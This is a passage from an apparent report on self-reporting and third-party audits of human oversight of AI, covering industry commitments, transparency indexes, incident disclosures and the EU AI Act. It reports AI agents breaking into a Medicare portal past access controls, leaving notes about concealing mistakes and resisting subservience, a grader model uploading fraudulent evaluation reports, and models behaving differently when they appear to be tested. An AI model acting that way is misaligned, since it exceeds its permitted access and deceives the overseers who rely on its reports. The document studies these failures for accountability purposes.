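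People can also hold an organisation to a written statement, as Cigna's patients did with its policies. Requiring a signature makes a particular person answerable for the statement. Since 2002, US law has required the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to certify its financial reports. An executive who had to sign a similar statement about human oversight would have a reason to find out what the overseers actually do. This works only if the statement is specific enough to be proved false. For example, "a physician opens the patient's file before each denial" can be checked against a log, but a claim that the company supervises its AI "appropriately" is hard to disprove.

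Finally, people may describe failures more frankly to colleagues than to an outsider who could punish or embarrass them, so a private review may collect problems that an auditor's interview would miss. Internal messages at Presto Automation, an American firm that sold voice-ordering technology to drive-through restaurants, are some evidence that people are franker with colleagues. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) quotes one executive who objected internally that the "AI is doing NONE of the work" while the firm was telling investors that its product took orders without people.

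The same messages show the argument's weakness, since people inside Presto were frank with each other but investors did not hear what they said. If staff expect their notes to be published, they may also write less down. Private self-examination is therefore a good way for an organisation to find its faults, but it helps outsiders only if the organisation shares its findings. It could share them without naming staff, or give the full review to a regulator in confidence.

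Some companies publish unflattering information about themselves. Anthropic published an employee's remark, quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, that "there are days where everything breaks and I don't understand why". OpenAI described an internal model that misbehaved so badly that the company took it offline to build new safeguards. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, called that account "one hell of a candid report".

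An admission that harms its author is usually more believable than a boast, but admitting that an AI model is hard to control can also work as advertising, because it suggests the model is powerful. According to thezvi, OpenAI kept the report off its official account because the company worried people would see it as self-promotional hype.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments on AI from 15 companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting their limits. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that the companies had kept these commitments.

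The research team split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, each taken word for word from the White House text. For each company and item, they searched what the company had published up to the end of 2024, leaving out press reports and leaks. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-item pairs, and the whole team settled disagreements.

The 16 companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies.

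The item closest to human oversight was a promise to empower "trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with misuse and harm. To earn the point, a company's documents had to identify such a team and indicate that it had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection qualified. OpenAI ranked first overall but did not earn this point, so a high total score does not reliably show that the people responsible for safety have any power.

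A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence that a company had kept its promise, not that the company had broken it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. They averaged about 17 percent, and eleven scored zero. Some may have had good security that they preferred not to describe.

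Companies could also earn points too easily. The highest average score, 92 percent, was for marking AI-made images and audio, but half the companies made no models that generate them and received the points automatically. The other half averaged 84 percent. Meta earned a point for protecting children through its work with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues credited constructive steps even where a company's other conduct contradicted them.

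The two researchers initially agreed on 75.6 percent of the scores, while two people answering at random would have agreed on about half. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the ambiguity of the commitments and to differences in how much detail companies publish. It is unclear, for example, what would count as "advancing privacy". A company can make such a promise in good faith while its customers understand it quite differently.

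The White House also did not set up a way to monitor the companies. After a year, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show that a company has met them, and that companies report on each commitment, perhaps six months after signing.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

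A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model on which many products are built. Since 2023, a group of university researchers has scored the companies that develop these models on how much they disclose. In the latest edition, from December 2025, they scored 13 companies on 100 items covering the data and computing power behind each company's main model, the model itself, and its use. The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

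Three of the index's 100 items are listed under accountability. They cover the developer's commitments to governments, whether it has an internal or external body that reviews core issues with the model before release, and whether it discloses a policy to protect whistleblowers. Other items cover whether the company discloses major security incidents and cases of misuse.

The item on a review body covers assigned oversight only at a model's release. A company could earn the point even if its board approved every model after ten minutes' discussion. The whistleblower item is less obviously about oversight but may be just as useful, because staff are often the first to know that a review is a formality.

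None of the index's 100 definitions covers how a company supervises the AI that its staff use to write code or run experiments. Several items have "internal" in their names, but they appear to concern the developer's own products, since one of them is the number of monthly active users. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was internal, so a company could score full marks without disclosing anything about the kind of oversight that failed there.

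Reporting to Stanford CRFM's transparency index is voluntary, and fewer companies now take part. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent (seven of 23) in 2025. The researchers compiled reports themselves for six important companies that had not submitted one, including Anthropic and xAI. They did not score the other ten, which included Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, all of which declined to take part. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer.

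Effort also affects the scores. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. Companies also gained almost ten points on average by correcting or adding to their disclosures after seeing their first results. A low score can therefore mean that a company is secretive or that it spent little time on the exercise.

The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the 17-point drop does not measure how much less companies disclosed, because Wan and colleagues had changed the test. Only nine items stayed the same, 55 were new and some of the others had become stricter. They describe the fall as a deterioration, and some companies did become less open. In 2025, for example, AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the computing power and energy used in training.

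Pairs of scorers agreed on 89 percent of the items in this index, compared with 76 percent for the White House promises. The researchers had written most of the index's items so that scorers could clearly decide whether each was met, with notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good answer. More precise questions probably explain much of the difference. They make self-reports easier to compare, but they do not ensure that the answers are true.

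### OpenAI's incident disclosures

OpenAI began to publish incidents systematically after outsiders had published one. On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The researchers had rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) recounts that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

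OpenAI published the framework later that month and called its earlier disclosures "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". Forlini (2026) points out in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that the framework is voluntary, which leaves OpenAI free to keep incidents to itself. The wiki affair shows that it had kept incidents to itself before, either by choice or because it had no procedure.

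The first six disclosures also varied in how precisely they reported the number of incidents. OpenAI reported that during one training run, a model left notes 27 times telling itself not to be subservient to people. Another model left notes "many" times about concealing mistakes. A third invented a web citation on multiple occasions, the earliest in October 2025, but OpenAI did not say how many. Readers cannot turn such figures into a rate or compare them with another company's.

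Public totals of AI incidents are also hard to interpret. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) shows that reported incidents reached a record 362 in 2025. The rise could reflect more failures, more use of AI or more willingness to report. A company that searches its records thoroughly will also find more incidents than one that does not, so a customer who avoids the company reporting the most incidents might be avoiding the one with the best monitoring.

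Even an honest organisation cannot report failures it has not noticed. By 16 October OpenAI had listed 19 cases, most of them from May or June, which it had not discovered or disclosed until months later. The four it added that week had all happened in June, and it did not learn of three of them until August or September. If a regulator had asked OpenAI in July for a list of June's incidents, the company could have left those three out in good faith.

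The documents on the Medicare breach make it possible to separate slow detection from slow reporting.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the email | 84 |
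| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness | 88 |

Fortune's *Expressed my disappointment* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI took too long to reveal the breach. OpenAI seems to have been unaware of the breach for up to 54 of the 83 days, which is a failure of oversight. It also failed to report the breach to the Australians for at least 29 days after learning of it. A deadline for notifying victims would have shortened only the second period.

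OpenAI sent its email to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, where it went unread for almost 36 hours. Australia's AI Safety Institute and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Part of the delay therefore occurred on the Australian side, though a call to a senior official might have avoided it.

Services Australia confirmed for itself that the weakness existed, with help from specialists who test systems by attacking them. It was harder to check OpenAI's assurance that its review had found "no evidence" that the agent accessed patient-level records, because that depended partly on OpenAI's own logs.

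Despite these gaps, the disclosures contain details about oversight that a policy document would probably leave out. In one case that OpenAI marked as critical, an internal model got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Another AI model, which graded the results, did not consistently flag this and marked some of the responses as correct. OpenAI has since blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation. It also extended its monitoring for misbehaviour to all evaluations and all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so the monitoring had presumably not covered all of them before.

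In the most recent of the 19 cases, from 6 October, an AI model that OpenAI used as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its evaluation findings. AINews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes how OpenAI also relies on AI to monitor the coding agents its staff use. If nobody checks what the monitoring system reports, a company that oversees its AI this way can publish a false account without any person having lied.

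### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish about automated research

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on how far AI does their own research and development. Bodkin and colleagues, who advocate their own kind of audit, compare these disclosures. Anthropic has reported on its staff's productivity, AI's role in the work, the resources used, and its ability to oversee AI agents and intervene in what they do. OpenAI has reported similar figures on productivity, as well as the speed of experiments, researchers' use of coding agents, and how often agents succeed or need a person to step in on tasks of different lengths.

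Anthropic's best-known figure is that its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work. On the scale Anthropic used, AI leads a task if it completes most of it from a high-level request while a person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". Because human supervision is part of the definition, the figure does not measure how closely people supervised the work. A task would count towards the 26 percent whether an engineer followed it closely or approved it at a glance.

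OpenAI's figures on interventions are closer to a measure of oversight but, like override rates, they do not show whether people stepped in when they should have. Bodkin and colleagues add that the figures do not distinguish a person who understood the code from one who only saw that it had failed and told the agent to try again. Outsiders can follow the trend from one report to the next, but neither company has said at what value of any of these metrics it would limit its use of AI.

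Some of the clearest statements about supervision are informal. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, published a list of steps by which organisations adopt AI and wrote that "Anthropic is on step 3 and pushing toward 4". At step 3, the development process is automated and people deal only with exceptions. At step 4, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once, Claude starts most of them, and people still look only at exceptions. His account describes how the work is supervised more clearly than a percentage does, but it is one employee's summary, and Anthropic could change its practices without correcting it.

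Anthropic has openly predicted that if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development". A company under such pressure may review much less code by the time anyone reads its last report, so reports on oversight need regular updating.

### Presto Automation's false claims

Presto's case is unusual because the SEC established in detail how the company's public statements differed from what its executives knew. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto claimed that its voice product eliminated human order taking. In the version built on Presto's own technology, software turned the customer's speech into text, and workers in countries such as the Philippines and India then entered every order. A more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, still needed a person to enter about 70 percent of orders.

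Presto also reported "non-intervention" rates above 95 percent, but these counted only interventions by restaurant staff, not those by the workers abroad. Some of its figures came from another company whose technology ran the product at Presto's largest customer, and Presto had not verified them independently. In October 2022 a senior executive warned colleagues against using the term "automation rate" with customers because it implied that nobody supervised the system. Several others raised similar concerns, but Presto did not explain its reliance on people in detail until October 2023, after learning of the SEC's investigation.

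The SEC found that Presto had misled investors and lacked proper disclosure controls, the procedures meant to get accurate information into public filings. Presto settled in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings. The settlement was non-monetary (Perera, 2025, *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product*). By then, more than three years had passed since the first misleading statements, and Nasdaq had already suspended trading in Presto's shares.

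Presto hid human involvement, but an organisation could use the same method to exaggerate its oversight. It could report that people review 95 percent of its AI's decisions while counting every click on an "approve" button as a review. To judge such a figure, a reader needs to know who counts as a reviewer, what that person has to do, and who collected the data. In Presto's case, this information was in internal messages and operating records that investors reading its filings could not see.

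## How a third-party audit of oversight works

An auditor can ask for internal records like Presto's, test them and tell outsiders the result.

Suppose a bank uses an AI model to assess loan applications. The bank says that a loan officer reviews every refusal the model recommends and overturns the wrong ones, and it hires an outside auditor to check the claim.

### From scope to follow-up

The auditor and the bank first agree which systems, offices and dates the audit will cover. A narrow scope can lead to a conclusion that is true but misleading. If the bank also uses AI to cut customers' credit limits and nobody reviews those cuts, an audit of loan refusals would miss the bank's biggest problem. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this "portfolio blindness". They also warn of "configuration drift", in which the system the auditor examined is no longer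 the one in use. For instance, the bank might later change a setting so that officers see only some of the refusals.

The criteria are the statements the auditor judges the evidence against. "A loan officer reviews every refusal" is too vague, because a click could count as a review. A better criterion is that the officer opens the applicant's file, records a reason and has the power to approve the loan. To check whether officers overturn wrong refusals, the auditor also needs a definition of a wrong refusal, such as one that breaks the bank's lending rules, and a minimum share that officers must catch. Article 14 of the AI Act sets no such minimum, so somebody has to choose one. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to set their own measures instead of only confirming the ones a company has picked.

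The auditor then needs access to files, logs, systems and staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors mainly need to talk to people, and that a million documents can be as useless to them as none (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). Some of what auditors see is secret, so they may have to work on the company's premises or on its monitored laptops. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). Only the researchers directly involved learn about an unreleased model, and they discuss it under a code name. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count the refusal against the company, and they cite financial auditing rules as a precedent.

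A signed statement from the bank's management mostly repeats the claim being audited. Logs are better evidence, especially if the auditor extracts them directly rather than relying on a spreadsheet the bank prepared.

The auditor can test the design by following a single refusal from the model's output to the letter the applicant receives, checking at each step whether the officer has the information and power to change the outcome. To test whether officers followed the procedure, the auditor compares the recorded reasons and review times for a sample of refusals with the files. To test whether officers catch errors, the auditor must have their decisions independently re-examined or plant errors for them to find. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the company cannot watch or influence.

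The bank may already have run its own seeded-error test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes between confirming a developer's own work and testing its claims by a different method. An auditor who repeats the bank's test might find that the bank scored it wrongly. But if the seeded errors were too easy to spot, repeating the test would give the same misleadingly good result, and the auditor would need to design a new one. The Frontier Model Forum also describes outsiders who supply expertise or extra labour for a developer's own testing, which may improve the tests but does not check the developer's claims.

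After testing, the auditor writes a conclusion. In financial auditing, a satisfied auditor gives a clean opinion. If the problems affect only one area, such as a branch that kept no logs, the auditor may approve everything else and name the exception. An auditor who finds the claim wrong as a whole gives an adverse opinion, and one who could not get enough evidence declines to give an opinion. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors in the draft, but not influence the conclusion.

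The company's board normally receives the full report, while the public may see a summary or nothing. Any published version should state what the auditor left out. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers might otherwise mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement. She runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the subject.

In the follow-up, the company fixes the faults and the auditor tests again. Brundage and colleagues expect that companies will sometimes fix faults before the auditor publishes. This helps customers, but a report with only the new results could hide that loan officers missed half of all errors until the month before. The auditor can prevent this by reporting both results. METR (2026) did something similar after reviewing a section of an Anthropic risk report. It published its original review with an updated one that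 covered the changes Anthropic planned to make, and listed the differences between the two. It also promised another review if Anthropic's final text differed in important ways.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

The level of assurance is how much confidence an auditor's conclusion is meant to give. Accountants use two main levels. For limited assurance, the auditor mostly asks questions and looks for odd figures, then reports having found nothing to suggest that the claim is wrong. For reasonable assurance, which is a high level but not certainty, the auditor tests enough evidence to state that the claim is right in all important respects.

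At the bank, an auditor giving limited assurance might interview a few officers and check that the number of recorded reviews matches the number of refusals. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also have to open a sample of files and check what the officers did with them.

A high level of assurance does not mean that the oversight is good. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor. High assurance also cannot make up for weak criteria, such as whether each of Cigna's denials was signed.

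Readers also need to know what date or period the conclusion covers. An auditor who checks on a single date can establish that a procedure exists and is well designed, but not that people follow it in a busy week two months later. To test whether the procedure works in practice, known as its operating effectiveness, the auditor needs evidence from a longer period. Suppose the bank's officers review every refusal from January to June, except during ten days in April when staff are short and a supervisor approves 900 refusals in bulk. An auditor who looks only at the reviews done on 30 June would find nothing wrong. If the 900 make up 5 percent of all refusals in the six months, an auditor who draws 59 refusals at random from the whole period has a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of them.

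A conclusion about January to June may no longer hold in July, particularly if the bank has installed a new version of the model. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to list the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings to lapse when an important assumption fails. They would review slow-changing areas such as governance once or twice a year, add a review after a new release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for anything that can change daily.

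### Four kinds of outside check

Organisations can point to several kinds of outside check when customers ask about their AI, and these differ in what they can show about human oversight.

| Check | What the outsider examines | Time covered | What a good result can show about human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | how the organisation manages its AI | an initial audit, then regular visits | people are responsible for oversight, and managers review the arrangements |
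| SOC 2 report, Type 1 | the design of selected controls | one date | a review step is suitably designed |
| SOC 2 report, Type 2 | the design and operation of selected controls | a period, often six to twelve months | staff carried out the review step |
| Model evaluation | what an AI model can do or tends to do | usually days or weeks | what overseers may have to deal with |
| Audit of company practice | decisions, records, systems and staff | whatever the scope sets | whether overseers catch errors, if the criteria include it |

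ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. To be certified, an organisation must have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess its risks, carry out internal audits and have senior managers review the results. It chooses controls to suit its risks and must justify leaving any out. A certification body first checks the documents and then looks for evidence that people follow them. It normally returns every year during the certificate's three-year term.

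A certificate would be good evidence that someone at the bank is in charge of the loan officers' reviews and that managers discuss how the reviews are going. But the standard does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Two banks could hold a certificate even if officers at one caught nine in ten wrong refusals and officers at the other caught two in ten.

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's report on controls at a company that provides services to others, such as a cloud software firm. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) developed it. The report covers security and, if the company chooses, availability, confidentiality, privacy and whether its systems process data completely and accurately. A Type 2 report also describes the accountant's tests and any exceptions, so a reader can learn more from it than from a certificate.

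Human oversight is not one of these categories, so a SOC 2 report covers it only if the company includes a relevant control, such as a person's approval before an AI agent makes a payment. Even a Type 2 report with no exceptions may show only that somebody gave the approval each time. Desai describes a new service from the AICPA and a company called AIUC that combines a SOC 2 report with AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents that involves technical tests every quarter. Those tests should reveal more about how the agents behave, but the person supervising an agent that passes them may still be inattentive.

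Model evaluations examine the AI system rather than the people around it. In September 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5, mainly to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at the company. METR had ten business days to run capability tests on five kinds of task, using the model through an API (an interface for outside software). METR said the work was not meant to verify whether Anthropic complied with thresholds in its own policies. Results like these can help a company decide how much human oversight a model needs, but they do not show how much oversight the company provides.

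A model may also behave differently during an evaluation. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to be an employee of an AI lab. An evaluator who seems to work at a lab might therefore see somewhat better behaviour than ordinary users.

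An audit of company practice has no standard content and can cover anything from the written policy to the errors that overseers missed, so readers have to check what the auditor examined. CDT, an American civil liberties group, notes in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that recent proposals use outside assessment to mean anything from an audit of a single use to a body that would test AI systems before release.

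### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that build frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. At each higher level, the auditor has more access, spends longer on the audit and accepts fewer claims without checking them.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the auditor can detect | What could still escape |
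|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | a few weeks to a few months | several versions of a model through an API; an organisation chart, written statements and some key staff | glaring gaps in policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | months at least | some of the model's internals; samples of logs; records of decisions and incidents; staff from several departments | negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | problems in areas not examined; sophisticated fraud |
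| AAL-3, high | several years | all models in full; any process or decision; internal messages about safety | most concealment and corner-cutting | very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditor's monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | continuous | records across all infrastructure that reveal tampering; surprise inspections by several independent teams | deliberate deception, even by a well-resourced company | entirely new methods of evasion |

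The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for human oversight. An AAL-1 auditor largely accepts what the company says, so the auditor can confirm that the company has assigned overseers but is unlikely to notice if they do no work. At AAL-2, auditors read records of decisions and ask staff how they make decisions in practice. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an AAL-2 audit concluding that a company followed its release procedure for a particular product. That would be evidence that people oversaw one decision.

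None of the listed methods directly measures how often human overseers catch mistakes. An AAL-3 auditor has the authority to examine any process, so could presumably add a test that plants errors and counts how many the overseers catch. Without such a test, even a long and intrusive audit might show that reviews took place but not how good they were.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that every developer of frontier AI undergo at least an AAL-1 audit, and that the leading developers soon move up to AAL-2. They acknowledge that an AAL-1 engagement would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. When they wrote in January 2026, auditors had carried out early pilots at AAL-1, and Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but both dates were very uncertain and depended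 on serious investment beginning soon. AAL-4 borrows from the methods used to verify arms control treaties, because they think governments may one day need it to verify an AI agreement between the United States and China.

The levels do not cover organisations that only use AI built by others, such as most hospitals and banks. Brundage and colleagues say that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too. This seems too strict for human oversight. An auditor can measure how many of an AI's wrong loan refusals the loan officers catch without knowing how the developer trained the model, although the result may not hold after the developer changes the model.

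### METR's pilot with four AI companies

In February and March 2026, METR carried out a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot was based on a proposal by METR (2025) for regular assessments of whether the leading AI companies, taken together, posed a serious near-term risk of losing control of their systems. Its subject was therefore narrower than human oversight in general. It was also not an audit in the strict sense, because METR set out to answer a question about risk rather than check the companies against agreed criteria.

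According to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, METR received technical access to each company's models and reviewed non-public information about the models' abilities, their behaviour and the company's controls. It then prepared a private report for each company. METR writes in its *Progress Report* (2026) that it had access to the companies' most capable internal models and learned how the companies used AI internally. Companies also told METR privately about incidents in which AI agents had misbehaved, and one METR researcher spent some weeks working inside Anthropic with access to its internal systems.

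METR combined this with its own evidence, including six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks that it set the models. It also used statements by the companies, for example that they had not deliberately trained their models to make their written reasoning look readable. Using several kinds of evidence made METR less dependent on any one company's account.

METR published its overall findings in May as the Frontier Risk Report. It concluded that AI agents inside AI companies could plausibly have started a small operation without permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to stop it. This is evidence about whether people could regain control in an emergency, but little evidence of how carefully they check the agents' everyday work. The conclusion also covers AI companies in general, so a customer cannot use it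 to tell which of the four supervises its agents best. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, from August to October 2026.

An outside assessor usually needs a company's permission to publish confidential evidence, on terms they agree beforehand. In METR's later evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, for example, METR drafted a summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. The terms of the pilot may have been different.

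Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact any part of their review or stop its publication. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions during Anthropic's check.

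In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". METR published the first results in November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This time Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

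METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers knew roughly where the gaps were, but they had to trust METR's judgement about much of the evidence. The two cases suggest that giving auditors more access does not necessarily give the public more evidence, because auditors who see more confidential information also have more to withhold from their reports.

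### The case for audits and the main objections

The argument that an audit gives outsiders better grounds for trust than a self-report has five premises:

1. Organisations that report on their own oversight have an interest in a good result.
2. Outside auditors do not share that interest.
3. Auditors can see enough to judge.
4. Agreed criteria exist for them to judge by.
5. Somebody acts on what they find.

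There is strong evidence that AI companies have an interest in good results when they assess themselves. Brundage and colleagues note that these companies compete on speed and market position while also deciding whether their own systems are too risky to release, which can put pressure on safety staff to approve a release early. But this interest does not make a company's report false, and companies also benefit from finding faults before customers do. The Frontier Model Forum stresses that a company's own teams know its systems best, and it holds that outside assessments can complement internal safety processes and corporate governance but do not replace them.

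Brundage and colleagues agree that audits complement internal work, and they argue that outsiders can help honest companies because members of a close team may keep their doubts to themselves. They differ from the Frontier Model Forum on how far audits should reach. The Forum's report describes assessments of models and their safeguards, which developers arrange at the times and depths they consider most useful. It leaves out broader auditing and checks of legal compliance. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it uses AI internally. This wider scope suits human oversight better, because tests of a model cannot reveal whether staff review its work. The Forum's members are also the companies that auditors would examine, so its preference for leaving the choice to developers deserves some caution.

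The second premise fails if auditors acquire interests of their own, for example because they depend on the company's fees or check controls they helped design. Desai points out that an accord between the White House and large AI companies, published in September 2026, calls for outside auditors or evaluators but does not define independence or say who is qualified. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that placing auditors alongside employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But an auditor who never meets the staff is likely to miss a great deal, so companies and auditors have to balance independence against access.

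Whether the third premise holds depends on the organisation. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. At a leading AI company, this would require rare and expensive specialists. Many deployers are much easier to audit. At Cigna, an auditor with access to the real logs would have learned a good deal from the review times alone.

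In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, disputes the fourth premise. She argues that nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI, and that companies' claims about it are too vague to verify or disprove. She would rather have outsiders investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own view and judge the investigators' work. METR's heavily redacted November assessment fell well short of that standard, though Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable.

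Her objection is much weaker for ordinary human oversight. An auditor does not need a settled science of AI risk to check whether a loan officer opened a file, or to count how many planted errors a radiologist caught. The difficulty is agreeing on how many missed errors are too many. Until a regulator or an industry body sets a limit, auditors can at least publish the share of errors that overseers caught and let readers decide whether it is enough.

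The fifth premise has some support. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These tests found safety problems that developers fixed before release, but the fixes were voluntary. Under the White House accord, the company's own teams deal with the risks that assessors find, while an independent committee of its board oversees the response. Outside pressure may be weak even where audits are compulsory. CDT cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

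Buyers may be better able to insist on changes. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy frontier AI, with especially strong requirements in areas such as health and defence. A public hospital system could then refuse to sign a contract until the developer had fixed the problems the auditor found.

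## What reports and audits cover, and what they leave out

Before relying on a report or an audit, a buyer has to know how much of the organisation's AI it covers. Coverage runs along four lines:

- Organisations. A law or a survey may apply only to developers, only to large ones, or only to volunteers.
- Systems. An organisation may report on the products it sells and leave out the AI its own staff use, such as the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal.
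- Period. A statement may describe one day, six months or no stated time at all.
- Claims. A report or an audit may deal with whether the organisation has assigned overseers, whether they review outputs, or whether they catch errors.

An audit can leave out systems, time periods and kinds of evidence, and these gaps compound. If a hospital uses 20 AI systems and an auditor examines five of them for six months, the audit covers 30 of the year's 240 system-months, or an eighth. If the auditor checks only that a doctor signed off each output, the audit provides no evidence, even for that eighth, about whether doctors caught errors.

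A self-report can easily cover more systems than an audit. A hospital with 20 AI systems, for example, could list them all on one page, even if an auditor examined only five. Without that list, an outsider may not realise that the audit left out the other 15. Organisations mostly decide what their reports and audits cover, except where the law sets the scope.

### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

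The AI Act treats two groups of systems as high-risk. The first covers a list of sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. The second covers AI in products that already need an outside safety check, such as many medical devices. An AI agent that writes a company's own code is in neither group.

Before selling a high-risk system, the developer needs a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the EU AI Act's requirements, including the oversight measures in Article 14. Under Article 43, who does the check depends on the type of system.

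- For most of the listed uses, the developer does it alone. It compares its own documents and quality management with the requirements, then signs a declaration that the system conforms.
- For biometric systems, such as face recognition, the developer can work alone only if it has applied official European standards or specifications in full. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved for this work.
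- For AI in products, the assessment is part of the product's existing approval. The maker of diagnostic software usually needs a notified body.

A developer can legally sell a credit-scoring model without any outsider having examined its human oversight. The developer's declaration is a self-report, although the developer is legally responsible for it.

A notified body also does its main work before the deployer's staff start overseeing the system. It can establish that the screen shows the right information and that the override works, but not whether loan officers at a particular bank will use them.

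Article 26 requires the deployer to assign competent overseers, follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must tell the developer and the authorities and stop using it. Article 27 requires public bodies and some private deployers to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights, describe their human oversight in that assessment, and send it to a national authority. Neither article requires a deployer to hire an outside auditor. Authorities can investigate, and the logs would help them, but a deployer could go for years without anyone from outside testing its overseers.

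These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law published that July, postponed them. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems (16 months later than planned) and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products (one year later). The Council of the European Union (2026) said the reasons included delays to technical standards and to national arrangements for conformity assessment. Until the duties apply, organisations that report on their compliance with Article 14, or pay an auditor to check it, do so voluntarily.

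The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that systems already on the market before the relevant date stay exempt after that date until their design changes significantly. A private employer could buy a hiring tool in November 2027 and use it for years without the Act's oversight requirements applying to it.

### Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

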